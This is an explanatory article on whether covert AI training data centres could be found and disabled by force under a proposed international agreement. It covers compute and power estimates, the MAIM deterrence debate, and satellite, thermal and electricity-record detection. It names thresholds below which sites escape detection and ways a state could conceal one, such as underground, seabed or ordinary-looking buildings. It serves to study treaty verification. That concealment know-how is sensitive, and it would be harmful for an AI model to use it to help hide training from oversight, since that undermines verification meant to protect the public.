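# Whether covert AI training facilities could be located and disabled by force

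## What a large training site consists of, and what stopping one would require

A covert AI training facility would be a data centre where a state, or a company it protects, secretly builds an advanced AI model in breach of an international limit. No such limit is in force, and in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that probably no large secret state-run site exists today. Their proposal still depends on other states being able to find such a site if one existed and, once everything milder had failed, disable it by force. Whether they could do so depends on chips, electricity, buildings and weapons, and is a separate question from whether such an attack would be lawful or worth the risk of war.

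### Training runs and the chips they need

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Scher and colleagues define training broadly to include later adjustments to a finished model, such as fine-tuning it for a narrower task. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

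IFP, an American think tank, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do the same computation. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip the field uses as its standard reference, performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single H100 running at full speed would need about 670 years. Developers therefore split the work across many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculated that 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in four days and perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

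Each chip in a training run handles a slice of the data or of the model, and because the slices depend on one another, the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needed far more traffic between chips than running a finished model did. This is the main reason developers pack chips into one building or campus with very fast cabling, and it is also why an attacker might have a single place to find and attack. Distributed training, in which chips at several places work on one model over a network, would weaken the assumption that there is a single site.

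### From chips to power and heat

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. By SemiAnalysis's count, the rest of its server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds some 575 watts per chip, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 kW. Servers for 100,000 H100s therefore draw about 130 MW. Storage machines and network switches bring the total for computing equipment, or "IT power", to roughly 150 MW. To account for cooling and electrical losses, the research group Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* for its catalogue of data centres, multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. On those factors, a site with 100,000 H100s needs a supply of 180 to 210 MW.

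*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder number, equating 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which newer chips can deliver with less power. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest American sites work out at about 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and nearly 1.3 kW for Amazon's site at New Carlisle. The figure of 1.3 kW at the server is the right one for a covert site stocked with actual H100s. A state with the newest chips would have less power to hide for the same amount of computing.

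Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat that the site must remove. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so a facility that draws 180 MW must shed close to 180 MW of heat for as long as it runs at that level. Heat output tracks power use closely enough that Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the type and number of its cooling units, which is one reason analysts hope to recognise such sites from above.

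A large training site consists of racks of chips, a fast network between them, an electrical supply (usually a grid substation with backup generators) and enough cooling to match that supply. Losing any of these would stop a training run, but they differ widely in cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on land, buildings and utility works. An attacker who destroyed the cooling but not the chips would leave the more expensive part of the site intact.

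### The largest sites and the smallest registered cluster

The largest known sites can draw about as much power as a large city. San Diego, for example, draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, in Indiana, first for November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon built it for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2, in Memphis, is second at 946 MW. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates that Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

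An agreement would also cover much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues propose that states register any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary eight-chip servers. Colossus 2 has about 70,000 times as much capacity.

The choice of 16 follows from the compute thresholds in the same draft, meaning the amounts of compute above which an agreement monitors or bans training. The draft's monitoring threshold is 10²² FLOP and its ban begins at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and chips that achieve half of their theoretical peak. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the ban in two years, which is slow enough to discourage most people from trying. The same arithmetic carries over to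 larger clusters, if one ignores the efficiency they lose to coordination:

| Cluster | Power of the servers | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 20 kW | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 MW | 28 hours |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 3 hours |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) | 946 MW, all IT equipment | 15 minutes |

A state could violate the draft's ban with a thousand chips running for two weeks, which would take far less electricity than a city uses. It might not take that risk for a model of that size, however. Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold deliberately low to leave a margin for better methods. It is a little under the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. A state that wanted to overtake everyone else would presumably want much more computing power. Epoch AI's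 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The size of the hidden site depends heavily on which of these cases one has in mind, and people who disagree about whether it could stay hidden are sometimes imagining sites of different sizes.

### The agreement and the threat behind it

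Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a likely cause of human extinction. In their draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of pre-existing models above 10²³. Within 120 days, members move every cluster over the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, chip types and quantities. The threshold applies to memory as well as speed, to counter training spread over many small clusters. Inspectors monitor what the chips do. Members block sales of AI chips to non-members by default.

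As a last resort, Article XII of the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against a state when credible evidence shows it is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits, even if that state never signed. Except in emergencies, members must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then use measures ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military action to destroy AI hardware. Other members promise not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation. Scher and colleagues state these threats explicitly, unlike most arms-control treaties, because they consider deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness.

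The best-known early statement of the idea is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay in Time magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wrote that governments should shut down all large training runs, cap the compute anyone may use, and track every GPU sold (the H100 is a GPU). If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he added, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Coverage such as Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* focused on the risk of war. Yudkowsky also assumed that intelligence services would know about the cluster and that an airstrike would be enough to stop it. A related theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, predicts that rival states will threaten one another's projects even without a treaty.

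### Four steps that must all succeed

Suppose an agreement like MIRI's is in force and a holdout state, one that has refused to join or has joined but is cheating, starts training in secret. To stop it, someone would have to notice that factories have made more chips than the registers account for, find the missing chips, and attack the site and disable it. The holdout would also have to be unable to replace what it lost.

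The threat fails if any step fails, so moderate confidence in each step gives rather little confidence in the whole. If every step had an 80% chance of success and the chances were independent, all four would succeed about 41% of the time. The 80% is only an illustration, and the chances are certainly not independent. For example, good sales records would help with noticing the gap and later with blocking replacements, while a deep tunnel would make the site harder to find and to bomb.

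Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently, into keeping monitored chips from illegal use, keeping new chips from leaking out of the system, and detecting hidden capacity. Their second task overlaps with the fourth step here, and their third with the first two. They assume that a hidden facility, once found, will be monitored or have its chips dismantled. This leaves open what happens if the owner refuses, the case in which force would become relevant.

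The first three steps have to be complete before the training run is. Training produces a file that its owner can copy and move, and bombing the building afterwards does not eliminate copies held elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model; after that, governments would have to police the running of models as well as their training. A 100-day run on 100,000 H100s would leave a little over three months between the first suspicion and the strike, unless someone had noticed the site during construction. Blocking replacement has no such deadline, but it has to continue for as long as the agreement does, which MIRI envisions as decades.

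A member could also violate the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting a forbidden run in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detection methods do not prevent this. The other members would already know the facility's location, so only the last two steps would remain.

### Two kinds of holdout

A small holdout that imports all its chips is in a weak position. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and Koopmanschap and Barten count three producers of the specialized memory used with them. If the governments with jurisdiction over these firms are members, sellers' records show roughly what the holdout owns, and a ban on further sales means it can re-equip a wrecked site only with smuggled chips.

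"Small" here refers to the chip industry, not the stock of chips. Malaysia imports its AI chips, yet Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya site there held about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. A state could openly buy that many chips and then decline to sign.

A great power that makes its own chips would pose a different problem because it keeps its own production records, can restock from its own factories, and can retaliate. The nearest case is China, whose emerging domestic supply chain Scher and colleagues mention as a caveat to their account of how narrow the industry is. The draft's institutions would be of limited help. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence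 services, which the draft provides for, and on Article XII, under which the Council reviews an attack but need not approve it beforehand.

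## The main views on whether force could work

Most published arguments about attacking AI projects concern the United States and China. Writers disagree about how vulnerable these projects are, how much of them a rival could see, and how long the damage would last. Some also warn that a strike could start a war, or question whether it would be legitimate.

### The view that large AI projects are easy to disable

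In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, and that each would threaten to sabotage the other's attempt. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine. The argument, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate it, goes roughly as follows:

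1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could probably dominate all others, and its rivals could not trust it to hold back.
2. Those rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
3. They have the means. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Developers' security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
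4. Repairing these weaknesses would take the developer a lot of time and effort, and would cost it ground in the race.

A state that expects sabotage then has a reason not to make the attempt. The case that force could work depends mainly on the claim that nobody can quickly hide or protect hardware on this scale.

MAIM relies on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe measures that gives the other side a chance to back down at each step. The ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres, and then to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Its authors call physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary", in a passage that a reader quoted beneath *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the forum post presenting the paper. Another reader doubted that the lower rungs would achieve much, arguing that a cyberattack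 disables a site for days or weeks at most and that there are dozens of major campuses under different owners. If that reader is right, the threat depends mainly on the physical strikes that the authors hoped to avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months to years, which would give a rival time to notice and interrupt. MIRI's draft agreement has a much earlier trigger, since leaving a cluster off the register breaks its rules, whatever the chips are doing.

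MIRI's technical governance team, which wrote the draft, also thinks a secret project would probably fail, though for somewhat different reasons. Its reply to the objection that states would simply cheat has four parts:

1. Almost all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors could follow new ones from the production line to a declared site.
2. Supplier audits, satellite images, power data and whistleblowers would bring most existing chips under monitoring. Any that escaped would gradually wear out, so the hidden stock would shrink.
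3. A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress, and a treaty body could keep track of a group that small.
4. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would pay for whatever verification it took, and would destroy infrastructure that its owner refused to open.

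The team acknowledges that leaders do not believe this today, and it does not claim that monitoring would catch every chip. One member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape. With 10,000, a cheat could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and 500,000 is nearly half the capacity of Colossus 2. The team's case therefore has to be that the unmonitored chips, though enough to break the limit, would be too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence. Nobody knows how many such an attempt would need. The point about skilled people has also weakened. The team said that verification would become harder once AI systems were doing the research, and they now do a growing share of it at the leading laboratories.

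MIRI would use force to uphold a treaty, but it does not think MAIM would work as first proposed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that automated research is about the latest point at which the line could be drawn. A laboratory that uses AI for ordinary programming is already close to automating research, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when it had done so. Abecassis would draw the line at chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

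### The view that the threat would fail

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could see enough of each other's work to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, share that doubt and add another, about whether the attacks would succeed. Both were writing about MAIM. Their combined case is:

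1. A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows roughly how far the project has got.
2. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but these are an unreliable guide to progress, because a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data may matter just as much.
3. Progress may come in bursts and at many laboratories at once, while each government hides its own work and spreads false information about it.
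4. A state might also train its models in concealed or underground data centres, or spread the work over several places.
5. An attack that hit its target might still not end the project, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere.
6. A government that is unsure whether its attack would work cannot threaten it convincingly.

Arnold illustrates two possible errors with hypothetical cases. In the false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, so Washington activates its sabotage plans. China was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the false negative, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first. Arnold's real example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built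 it with considerably less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

These examples are more damaging to MAIM than to a treaty. Arnold says R1 surprised people because DeepSeek had achieved so much with modest resources, and does not suggest that it had hidden a data centre. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would not have to guess what a member wanted its unregistered chips for. False positives would still be possible with a state that never signed, which may own a large stock of chips for ordinary reasons. A stockpile alone would be weak evidence on which to base an attack under Article XII. False negatives are a problem for a treaty too, because an architecture that needed far less compute could run at a site too small for anyone to find.

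Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Two of the seven concern whether force could work. A state can see incoming missiles, but an AI project may be hidden, and even if it is open, other states may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are. A nuclear counterattack is also almost certain to do terrible damage, while Wildeford and Delaney regard attacks on AI projects as theoretical, with no guarantee of success.

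Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They point out that MAIM is preventive. A state attacks before the rival project is complete, so it does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. This is a good answer to the parts of the nuclear comparison that concern retaliation, but it leaves open whether the attacker could detect the project and disable it. On detection, they say that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which may well be true but does not show how a state could find a hidden site.

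They have a stronger reply about protected sites. A state that fortifies its computers diverts resources from research and gives rivals evidence of its intentions. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, added that one state could threaten to attack another's large underground data centre during construction. That would work only if the attacker noticed the excavation and worked out what it was for.

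The two camps disagree mainly about what a state could do with several years to prepare, and less about present conditions. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, sets out the counterargument that compute is very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, and that defending it would be slow and expensive. The same defender of MAIM conceded that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. He or she thought neither was a problem yet, because security is poor and there are few frontier data centres, but expected both to become problems. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if its supporters fixed its observability problems.

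Delaney also put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the attacker:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that superintelligence in American hands alone would leave it nearly powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | about 60% |
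| All three | about 25% |

Delaney's 25% mostly reflects doubt about what the two governments would believe and dare to do, rather than about whether sabotage is technically possible. Delaney expects that a determined China could do fairly effective damage even without nuclear weapons.

### The view that force works only above a certain size and for a limited time

No single author defends this position as a whole. It joins Koopmanschap and Barten's work on detection to the conclusions of people who have tried to estimate what an attack would achieve:

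1. Outsiders can usually find a very large site, but its physical signs fade as the site gets smaller. For sites that nobody has tried to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten put the change at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Controls on new chips hold up better, because they depend on how few firms make the chips and hardly at all on the size of the site where they end up.
3. Better algorithms and better chips shrink the site that a dangerous project needs, so over time more projects become too small to detect.
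4. An attack destroys hardware, which the owner may be able to replace, and leaves the owner's knowledge of how to build AI intact. It delays the project without ending it.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size of site or training run at which a measure stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other measures an agreement would need. How much this matters depends on the chip controls. If members could account for every new chip once the agreement began, they would need to search only for chips that states had hidden earlier. If new chips kept escaping the controls, the search would never end and would get harder as the sites got smaller.

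They caution that their size estimate rests on one study using open sources, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Concealment could hide larger ones, though they say its effects are very uncertain. The exact number is therefore much less certain than the general pattern that smaller sites are harder to detect.

Advocates and critics of force have both supported the claim that attacks only delay a project. Abecassis took part in tabletop war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, and the result of any such game depends heavily on what its players and organisers assume about the damage. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could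 have reached. Abecassis expects a similar weapon to miss most AI chips too, because they vary in design and belong to different operators, who could cut the power when an attack began. Researchers who have modelled physical strikes on a rival's compute also find delays of a few years at most.

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept much of this. They say MAIM should hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. A delay of two or three years might be enough for that. MIRI needs a longer one, since its agreement might have to last for decades. But the forecast of a short delay is less persuasive for a small country that imports its chips and faces a ban on chip sales, because the modelled strikes hit great powers that keep racing and replace what they lose.

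### The facts in dispute

The three views make different assumptions about seven matters of fact:

1. **Whether heat, power lines and cooling equipment give a site away.** Hendrycks and Khoja think a frontier data centre is too big and too hot to bury easily. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider satellite monitoring highly feasible, but warn that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may not even distinguish them from other industrial buildings.
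2. **Whether chip records reveal what is missing.** MIRI's team and Koopmanschap and Barten are both fairly confident about tracking new chips. Chips already sold when an agreement begins are harder to account for.
3. **Whether a determined state could hide a site.** Wildeford and Delaney suggest building underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even the seabed could hold enough hardware for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though maintenance would be extremely difficult and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a much easier disguise.
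4. **Whether bombs could disable a site once someone had found it.** Supporters of MAIM assume that most sites will stay above ground. Their critics expect a sufficiently motivated state to build hardened ones.
5. **Whether distributed training leaves nothing to strike.** Wildeford and Delaney think AI development is becoming less tied to particular buildings. MAIM's defenders answer that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated so that each remained vulnerable to the other.
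6. **How fast the compute needed is falling.** Every estimate of what outsiders can find assumes some minimum size for a dangerous project, and Arnold's DeepSeek example suggests that this minimum could drop without much warning.
7. **How much delay a successful strike would buy.** The answer depends on how quickly the owner can replace its chips, and on how much it can still do with those that survive.

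## Whether heat, power lines and cooling equipment give a site away

A state may leave a data centre off an agreement's register without disguising it, perhaps because it never signed the agreement or assumes that nobody will look. It would then build the usual halls, cooling plant and substation without announcing them. Such a site should be easier to detect than one whose owner has buried it, screened it or taken it off the grid, so observers' success in finding undisguised sites is roughly the best they could hope for with hidden ones.

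Most published successes come from people who already had some idea where to look. Several of the methods below work well for checking a suspected site but are nearly useless for searching a whole country, which is much harder.

### What an ordinary site looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise these sites in ordinary optical images. It covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and assumes that each pixel covers no more than 50 centimetres of ground. A data hall this large is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white to reflect sunlight. A large warehouse looks much the same, so analysts tell the two apart by what is around the walls, which at a warehouse is mostly lorries and loading bays.

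Cooling equipment is the best clue, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names it as the feature most likely to set a data centre apart from other industrial buildings. Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water, and they stand in rectangular clusters with round fan openings a few metres across. The water-cooled chillers connected to them are usually indoors, so only the towers are visible. Air-cooled chillers, which blow heat into the air, look like shipping containers topped with a grid of much smaller fans. Analysts can make out these fans only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel.

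A substation, which steps down the voltage from the transmission lines, is easier to spot but is weaker evidence, because a steelworks or a chip factory needs one too. In the United States it is typically an open grey lot full of transformers and steel frames, and sharp images also show the pylons leading to it. But operators in China and the Gulf often put the equipment inside a plain building, and the last stretch of cable may run underground.

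Backup generators are more distinctive, appearing as rows of thin rectangles along the side of the hall, with exhaust stacks and no fans. However, a site built only for training might need few of them. It would have no customers to serve, and developers save a run's progress at intervals, so a power cut would set the run back by only some hours. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

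Construction gives the earliest warning. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask that verification be both "early" and "reliable", meaning that it should expose a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Cleared land meets the first requirement well. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days. The free images are too coarse to show a fan, but they do show a field turning into a building site. Large data centres take months or years to finish and open in stages, so an observer who noticed the groundwork would have far longer to respond than the hundred days or so that a big training run might last.

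Analysts can also use these images to check what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' guide follows two sites over time, Khazna's data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds that announcements and permits did not match what was happening there. A smaller cluster might never have a construction site to photograph, because its owner could install it in an existing building.

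### From a news report to a figure in megawatts

The researchers who compile Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres usually begin with a lead, such as a company announcement, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. A New York Times report first alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they scanned satellite images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park.

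If the images do not show where a site is, analysts use AI tools to search public documents for an address. An American data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often lists their number and size.

They then work out how much heat the site's cooling equipment could remove. They identify the type of equipment, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans and the floor space. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a capacity per unit. The rest is arithmetic:

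IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of about 30 MW per tower and 210.5 MW for the building. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. The cooling plant also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the building's capacity is divided by an overhead, which is between 1 and 1.2 for a company like Google. The computing equipment in the building could therefore draw roughly 175 to 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

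Epoch AI has been able to check its model against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and the match was nearly perfect in both. But the same equipment can run at different operating points, so the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Against less direct figures, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure, though the researchers had adjusted the model using some of those comparisons. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

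A 40% error in estimating a site's power would matter little to a government deciding whether a violation had occurred. A bigger problem is that the method depends on visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious fans outside, even though it wasn't designed to deceive satellites. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power, but a holdout with older or less densely packed hardware could keep using it.

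On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project. Neither figure is a detection rate, because the capacity missing from the catalogue includes sites that Epoch AI never tried to find. It catalogues the biggest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has only recently begun to look much beyond the United States. Still, this small research group tripled its coverage in about a year using commercial images and public records, and an intelligence service could presumably do better.

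But nearly every entry in the catalogue began with a document or a news story, and a government that wanted to keep a site secret would not publish its permits. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites even in the United States, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute.

### What thermal satellites add

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat, which could make it stand out in an infrared image. Koopmanschap and Barten put the area of a 10 MW site at 2,000 square metres. Spread over that area, the heat would amount to 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times the strongest sunlight. If the roof had to radiate all of it by itself, it would settle at around 280 °C.

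A real roof stays far cooler than that because pipes carry the heat to the cooling plant. In a cooling tower, most of that heat goes into evaporating water. Turning a kilogram of water into vapour takes about 2.4 million joules, so a 10 MW site could get rid of all its heat by evaporating some four litres a second, or about 360 tonnes a day, while the water in the tower stayed at around 30 °C. A thermal camera records the temperature of surfaces, so the energy in the vapour hardly shows. Air-cooled chillers run hotter, but they too spread the heat through a huge volume of air, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use. Carrying off 10 MW with air that warms by 10 °C takes more than 800 cubic metres of air every second.

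Whether the few remaining patches of warm metal and water show up in a satellite image depends on the size of its pixels. Suppose a cooling tower ten metres square is 15 °C warmer than the ground around it at night. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so the tower fills a hundredth of one pixel and raises its average temperature by 0.15 °C. The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-metre pixels. The tower would cover about eight of these, and each would show close to the full 15 °C difference.

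Waste heat from data centres near Tokyo was faint when averaged over a wide area. Harper (2026) reports in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* that Jiawei Jing and colleagues compared 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres with control sites. At night, when waste heat should be most obvious, the change directly above the buildings was negligible, and across whole clusters it was below 0.3 °C. By day the ground was about 2 °C cooler than before, because pale roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. An analyst looking for hot spots in such images could miss a working data centre.

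An earlier study estimated that the sites warmed their surroundings by 2 °C on average and by up to 9 °C, with effects reaching as far as 10 kilometres. Jing's team calculated that this would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites can release. Even a gigawatt of heat, spread over a circle with a 10-kilometre radius, adds only about 3 watts per square metre. Judge (2026), an analyst at the research firm Uptime Institute, similarly called waste heat a minimal contributor to local warming at present.

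Sharp thermal images can show whether a known site is running. In an image that SatVu (2025) released of a bitcoin-mining centre at Rockdale, Texas, warm chillers and transformers stand out from idle ones. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before an owner announces it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is plausible. Under an agreement, the images would help to distinguish a finished shell from a working cluster, and to check that an owner had switched off a site as promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests also checking whether a building stays within a narrow band of temperature while others warm and cool, as a data centre may do because its chips run day and night.

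Few such images have been available. According to the European Space Agency, SatVu's first satellite worked for only about six months in 2023, so the Rockdale picture was probably around two years old when the company released it. The second satellite launched on 30 March 2026, and in July the World Meteorological Organization listed it as operational, in an orbit that crosses the equator at noon and around midnight local time. SatVu says in *First light, real insight* (2026) that the satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the refinery's first products.

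SatVu already knew where the refinery was. Searching for an unknown site would be harder, because each image covers 16 square kilometres and photographing a country of a million square kilometres once would take 62,500 of them. Cloud also blocks thermal infrared. The Rockdale image further weakens the company's case, because the site mines bitcoin and nothing about its heat distinguishes that from training an AI model.

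### Round-the-clock electricity use

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A cluster in continuous use draws nearly the same amount at all hours, and an electricity company could search its meter records for customers with that pattern.

A search for sites that draw power around the clock would also find aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the US Energy Information Administration, count 137 bitcoin mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW each, enough for 75,000 H100-equivalents by their rule of 1 kW apiece. A search that included sites below about 1 MW would also pick up large hospitals, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration.

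Meter records are more useful for checking a site that has already attracted attention. A quiet building on an industrial estate that draws 10 MW all night needs an explanation, even if its roof looks ordinary. But meter records are harder to obtain than satellite images. A satellite can pass over any country without permission, whereas the records belong to the utility, and in a holdout state the utility will probably do as the government tells it. If that government wants to hide a cluster, the records are unreliable.

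Two other signals are even harder to detect from a distance. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays on cables inside the building, so someone tapping the outside connection would see only modest, irregular downloads. Detecting the noise and vibration of fans and compressors takes instruments close to the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten class such measurements as a way to confirm an existing suspicion.

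### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes, and rate how well each method would work if the owner made no effort at concealment:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large towers or long rows of chillers | Work | Work | Work |
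| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The ratings depend mainly on the cooling equipment. Large ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have any kind of cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to draw an analyst's attention.

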